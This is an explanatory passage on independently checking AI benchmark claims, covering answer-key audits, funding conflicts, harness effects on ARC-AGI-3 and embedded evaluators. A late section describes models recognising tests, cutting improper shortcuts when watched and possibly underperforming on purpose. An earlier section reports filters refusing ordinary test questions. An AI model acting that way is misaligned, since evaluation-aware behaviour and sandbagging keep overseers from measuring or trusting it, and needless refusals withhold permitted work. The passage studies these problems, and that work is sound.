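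The operators are right that luck alone probably can't produce gains of 50 or 100 points after thousands of votes. But a version that is really better at winning votes on Chatbot Arena may not be better at other work, and if the developer releases a different version, the rating doesn't apply to it. Private tests also give developers more of the site's prompts to train on. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, using Arena data for 70% of a model's fine-tuning examples raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this benchmark uses only 500 fixed questions and is judged by a model, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

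Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the developers they said had benefited, and LMArena was defending its own product.

The site, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 2026, still lets developers test several versions in private. If a developer then releases one of them, Arena marks that version's rating as preliminary until it collects enough new votes, which should remove most of the effect of luck. Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish the ratings of all private versions, but Arena still shares those only with the developer, so readers can't see how many versions the developer tried.

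## Having a result validated independently

Readers usually can't see how many versions of a model a developer tried or which settings it used, so they need someone outside the company to check the model's scores. The outsider might only regrade the model's existing answers, or might design a new test. Redoing more of the work can catch more kinds of error.

### Four ways to check a score

| What the outsider does | Errors this can catch | Errors it misses |
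|---|---|---|
| Rescores the saved replies | Wrong answer keys, faulty marking programs, miscounts | A lucky run, or replies picked from several runs |
| Reruns the same test | Lucky runs, undisclosed tools, a version the public can't use | Test items in the training data |
| Runs a private test of the same kind | Memorised items | Heavy practice on that kind of item, or a task that measures the wrong ability |
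| Designs a new test of the same claim | A task that measures the wrong ability | Faults in the new test |

Suppose a developer says that its model has an excellent command of English because it gets 97% of long sums right, and the 97% is accurate. Outsiders will also get 97% if they rescore the replies, rerun the test, or write new sums and keep them secret. These checks confirm the score, but they don't test whether accuracy on sums is evidence of a command of English, because they keep the developer's task. To check the claim about English, an outsider has to choose a task that tests English, such as minimal pairs with invented words.

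If the new test gives a different result, either test could be at fault. The outsider can learn more by adding a third test. If the results of two English tests agree with each other but not with the arithmetic results, arithmetic is probably the poor measure.

Scores on interactive puzzles show why a hidden test may not be enough. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. That was almost four times GPT-5.6's 7.78%, according to *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC tests. The news site The Decoder reported smaller gains on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, where Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5.

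Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder calls this plausible but has no proof. Testing the model on hidden games in the same format can't show whether this happened. The Witness test could, but there is little evidence so far. ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Kimi K3 or Fable 5, so we can't check whether the three models rank in the same order on both tests.

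### Agreeing the terms before the test

Before testing, the validator and the developer should write down the exact claim and the result that would count against it. If the claim is that a model gets 99% of 20-digit sums right without tools, they might agree to test it on 500 new sums and reject the claim if the model gets fewer than 490 right. A model that meets the claim would fail by chance about 1% of the time, while a model that gets 97% right would pass about one time in nine. If they chose the threshold after seeing a score of 488, each side could argue for a threshold that suited it.

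When scores are combined, the choice of weights can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 90 on arithmetic and 60 on grammar, and model B scores 60 and 90. If arithmetic counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 78 to 72, and if grammar counts for 60%, B wins by the same margin. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that evaluators declare any weights before they score the model, and justify them by the intended use.

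The agreement should also specify the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the tools, the token limit and the number of attempts. It should specify the *harness*, the software that passes the test to the model and carries out its replies, because the harness can change a score by 80 points, as the ARC-AGI-3 results below show.

The validator then has to protect the items. It can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so the items never leave them. This is usually impossible with commercial models, so ARC Prize requires developers not to keep the questions it sends. ARC Prize also leaves web search off, because a model that searched for help with a hidden puzzle could put part of it on the web.

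After the test, the validator should publish the model's full replies so that others can rescore them. If the replies would reveal items it wants to reuse, it should say why it is withholding them. It can also publish a *hash* of the test file before the test begins. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. When the validator releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody altered the items after seeing the scores.

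Dhar and colleagues add that a report should name the outside evaluator and the model version it tested, and tell readers how to challenge a result. They also want developers to publish deadlines for answering challenges, and to correct the report or retest if a challenge proves right.

### Checking the answer key

Even experts make mistakes in answer keys, and these mistakes matter more as models improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. Many of the answers were formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways, so the team supplied values for the quantities involved and asked for numbers. For instance, instead of a formula for how often axions (hypothetical particles) convert to light in a solid, the team asked for the rate at two given masses.

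OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly. The team had initially marked several more answers wrong, but when it went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. Without this check, the team would have counted the physicists' errors against the model and published a lower score.

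Checking only the answers where the model and the key disagree will miss any mistake they share. Physicists who have seen the model's answer may also lean towards it when they rework the problem. It is safer to have two people solve each problem separately before the test, as was done for the school word problems in GSM1k. After the test, the validator can recheck a random sample of the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong.

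Chandra and colleagues report other weaknesses. They discovered only after the final runs that two prompts left a convention open, so they accepted answers under each convention that the models had used. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so an answer could have leaked. The team also ran each system only once under each set of conditions. Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is compatible, at a 95% confidence level, with a true accuracy from 89% to almost 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right, all of which Astra also got right. If the two were equally good, all three differences would still favor the same system one time in four, the same chance as three coins all landing the same way.

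Other physics tests have far worse answer keys. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test of graduate-level knowledge. A model's answers to all 98 had been marked wrong. The audit found the benchmark at fault for 86 of them, the grader for 4 and the model for only 8. Without the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79%. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the audit removed only questions that a model had failed. In another test, on the physics of solids and liquids, the reviewers found errors in 30 of the 50 questions. After they repaired 29 and dropped one, the same model's score rose from 61% to 87%.

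A rough formula shows what such errors do to a comparison. If a fraction e of the answers in the key are wrong, and the model's answers never match the wrong ones, a model with true accuracy a will score about

a × (1 − e)

If 30% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that is right 98% of the time scores 69%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 56%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to about 13, and even a perfect model can't score more than 70%. If every leading model seems stuck at the same score on a benchmark, the key may therefore be faulty.

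### Who pays for a test and who sees it

Good private tests cost a lot to make, and the companies with the most money are often the ones whose models need testing. The best-known example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI created it with money from OpenAI, but many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it didn't know about the funding. After complaints, Epoch AI explained the arrangement in January 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

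OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

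In a reply under the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement. Epoch admitted it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

The withheld solutions allow a check, because a model that had trained on the other solutions should do worse on the problems whose solutions were withheld. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In the hardest tier, Epoch had withheld 20 of the 48 problems completely, and the model solved 55% of those and 25% of the problems OpenAI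 had.

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. That is reassuring, but the check is weak because only 53 solutions in the easier tiers were withheld. The 95% interval for the 10-point difference therefore runs from about −5 to 25, and a leak that raised scores on the other problems by 20 points could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI also had the text of those 53 problems and could have worked out its own solutions, although there is no evidence that it did.

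FrontierMath also had more errors than Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI had once known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and, to be cautious, assumed an error rate of 10%. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrected edition, released in June, changed 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the collection in total.

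These errors may have gone unnoticed partly because few mathematicians could read the problems. Keeping problems private protects a test from memorisation, but it also keeps out people who might find faults or repeat the result. As a compromise, Epoch publishes 12 of the problems as samples and keeps the rest private. Publishing every problem wouldn't guarantee a test without errors either, as the errors in Humanity's Last Exam show.

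Epoch AI's newer tests avoid part of the conflict by using problems that nobody has solved, so there are no answers to leak. For one of these tests, a program checks the proposed solutions. Epoch AI sells access to such programs and promises to treat all buyers alike, according to its *FrontierMath* page on open problems. Another test uses unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. By the end of October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the Erdős problems, and Epoch AI links to proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

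Readers of a proof of this kind need very little trust in whoever ran the test, because they can run the checker themselves. Few other abilities can be checked so independently. For example, no program can confirm in the same way that an essay is well argued or that a translation sounds natural.

### Public and hidden scores on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have ranged from almost 0 to 100 within a single year. The systems played different games under different conditions, so a reader who compares the numbers directly will draw the wrong conclusions:

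| System | Games | Who reported it, and conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banwait's agent | Hidden | Official competition score; one graphics processor, nine hours, no internet | 16.53 |
| First milestone winner in the same competition | Hidden | The same | 1.21 |
| NVIDIA's agent, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 | Public | Self-reported; no limits | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's own features | Public | Self-reported; no limits | 99.99 |
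| GPT-5.5 | Hidden | ARC Prize | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | Hidden | ARC Prize | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own features | Hidden | ARC Prize | 99.9 |

Banwait lists the first four scores. The systems that scored 16.53 and 100 used different models, and only one had to run offline on a single processor, so the gap alone doesn't show that success on the public games comes from memorisation and disappears on hidden ones. The fair comparison for 16.53 is 1.21, which another team scored on the hidden games under the same limits.

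GPT-5.5's two scores make a fairer comparison because they come from the same model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 0.43% on hidden games, against a self-reported 99.99% on public games. Leaked or practised games might explain the gap, or the harness might. The tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a harness can change scores on the same games.

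ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Switching to it raised Astra's score on the hidden games from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort, and from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort. The harness could account for a large part of GPT-5.5's gap too, although nobody has shown that it does.

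ARC Prize now reports results under both harnesses because the standard one compares models under the same simple conditions, while the other measures what a customer can get from a particular company's product. François Chollet, who created ARC, accepts settings that any customer can use but not software built for the benchmark. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he conceded that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

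Near-perfect scores now appear on ARC Prize's list as well as in developers' own reports. By 20 November 2026, the list gave GPT-6.2 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Other recent models scored far lower, including Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35% and Grok 4.7 at 10.05%. GPT-6 is listed at 99.95%, close to its score with OpenAI's own features and far above the 62.7% it scored with the standard harness. The top scores therefore don't measure how well models play under the same simple conditions.

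ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* mostly lists self-reported scores on public puzzles, and ARC Prize says it can't vouch for these scores. If it decides to verify an outside team's system, it compares the system's scores on public and hidden tasks. It accepts a new score only if the two are within 3 points of each other on ARC-AGI-2, or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. It set these limits in advance. The ARC-AGI-3 limit is wider because its public games are harder than the hidden ones.

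Cost limits how much checking anyone can do. ARC Prize's written policy caps each run at $10,000, yet every published run of GPT-6 Astra cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. People in the human comparison group cost about $13 per game. Because model runs are so expensive, ARC Prize runs each test only once, which can leave puzzling results unexplained. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and only 17.5% with a little reasoning. Repeated runs might show whether that was chance. Some tests cost far less to run. Running Astra on all 50 physics problems cost about $116, so the experts' time was probably the greater expense there.

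### Models that change, refuse or recognise the test

A validated score applies only to the version tested, which can be hard to identify with a commercial model. When outside testers tried Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, safety filters screened every prompt. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the filters blocked some ordinary test questions. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those questions instead, and the switch appeared only in a separate log. Testers who connected to the model directly got a refusal.

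The testing company Vals AI published results for two ways of handling questions that Anthropic's filters blocked. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. Neither score isolates Fable 5's knowledge of science, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one mostly reflects the filters. Both are useful to a customer, but Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, so the scores may soon be out of date.

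Anthropic also insisted on keeping all prompts for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to test Fable 5 under that condition because it would have had to hand over its hidden puzzles. ARC Prize's list now includes the model's scores on the two older ARC tests.

Testers can reduce these problems by recording the version name and date, searching the logs for substitutions, and repeating a small part of the test at intervals. If a model got 95 of 100 private sums right in June and gets only 70 right in September, something has changed, even if the version name is the same.

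A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs of this than in the previous model. Keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent it, because a new item can still look like a test. For example, suspiciously round figures for an invented company may be enough to reveal the test.

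Whether a model recognises a test matters most when the test measures conduct. Suppose a model takes improper shortcuts in 5% of real tasks but only 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the test tasks, the tester will measure a rate of 2.6% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%), about half the true rate. On a test of sums or grammar, recognition makes no difference if the model does its best either way, but it would matter if the model deliberately did badly, for example because developers restrict models that seem too capable.

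Testers can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, but it may recognise the test without mentioning it there. A better check is to compare its behaviour in the test with records of similar tasks from ordinary use. Usually only the developer has those records, which is one reason to let evaluators work inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Several developers have recently given outside evaluators much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

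OpenAI (November 2026) followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. METR now works inside two competing companies, so it may notice when one skips a check that the other makes, but it could also miss the same problem at both.

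Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The commitments are voluntary, and each company hires its own auditor. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before they know what to audit against. Auditing controls also differs from testing a model, because an auditor could confirm that a company follows its testing procedure without rerunning any of the tests.

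Evaluators with enough access can confirm which version the company tested, search the training data for test items, and see the scores that the company left out of its announcement. Outsiders can rarely work this out from what companies publish. Türkoğlu found that only one of 40 reports on open-weight models disclosed all three of the training data mixture, the number of tokens and the amount of computation.

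This access makes evaluators dependent on the company, which chooses whom to admit and need not invite them back. They therefore have a reason to soften their criticism even if nobody asks them to. The pressure can also be explicit, as in the FrontierMath contract, which required Epoch to ask OpenAI before saying who was paying. ARC Prize's greater independence made it easier to refuse Anthropic's terms for Fable 5 and say why.

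ARC Prize isn't completely independent either. When it announced its verification programme in November 2025, it welcomed five AI companies as donors. It says that donations buy no influence, publishes the donors' names, and excludes staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about testing it. A panel of academics reviews its methods, but not each result. These are sensible precautions, but readers still have to trust that ARC Prize follows them.

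Being outside the company is little disadvantage when checking a claim about arithmetic or grammar in a model that anyone can use. An outsider can write private test items, pay for the replies and publish everything without asking permission. Inside access matters more for unreleased models, for questions about training data, and for finding out whether a model behaves differently in tests. An outsider could also design and run the test, then give the items to an evaluator inside the company, who would search the training data for them and confirm which version of the model had answered.
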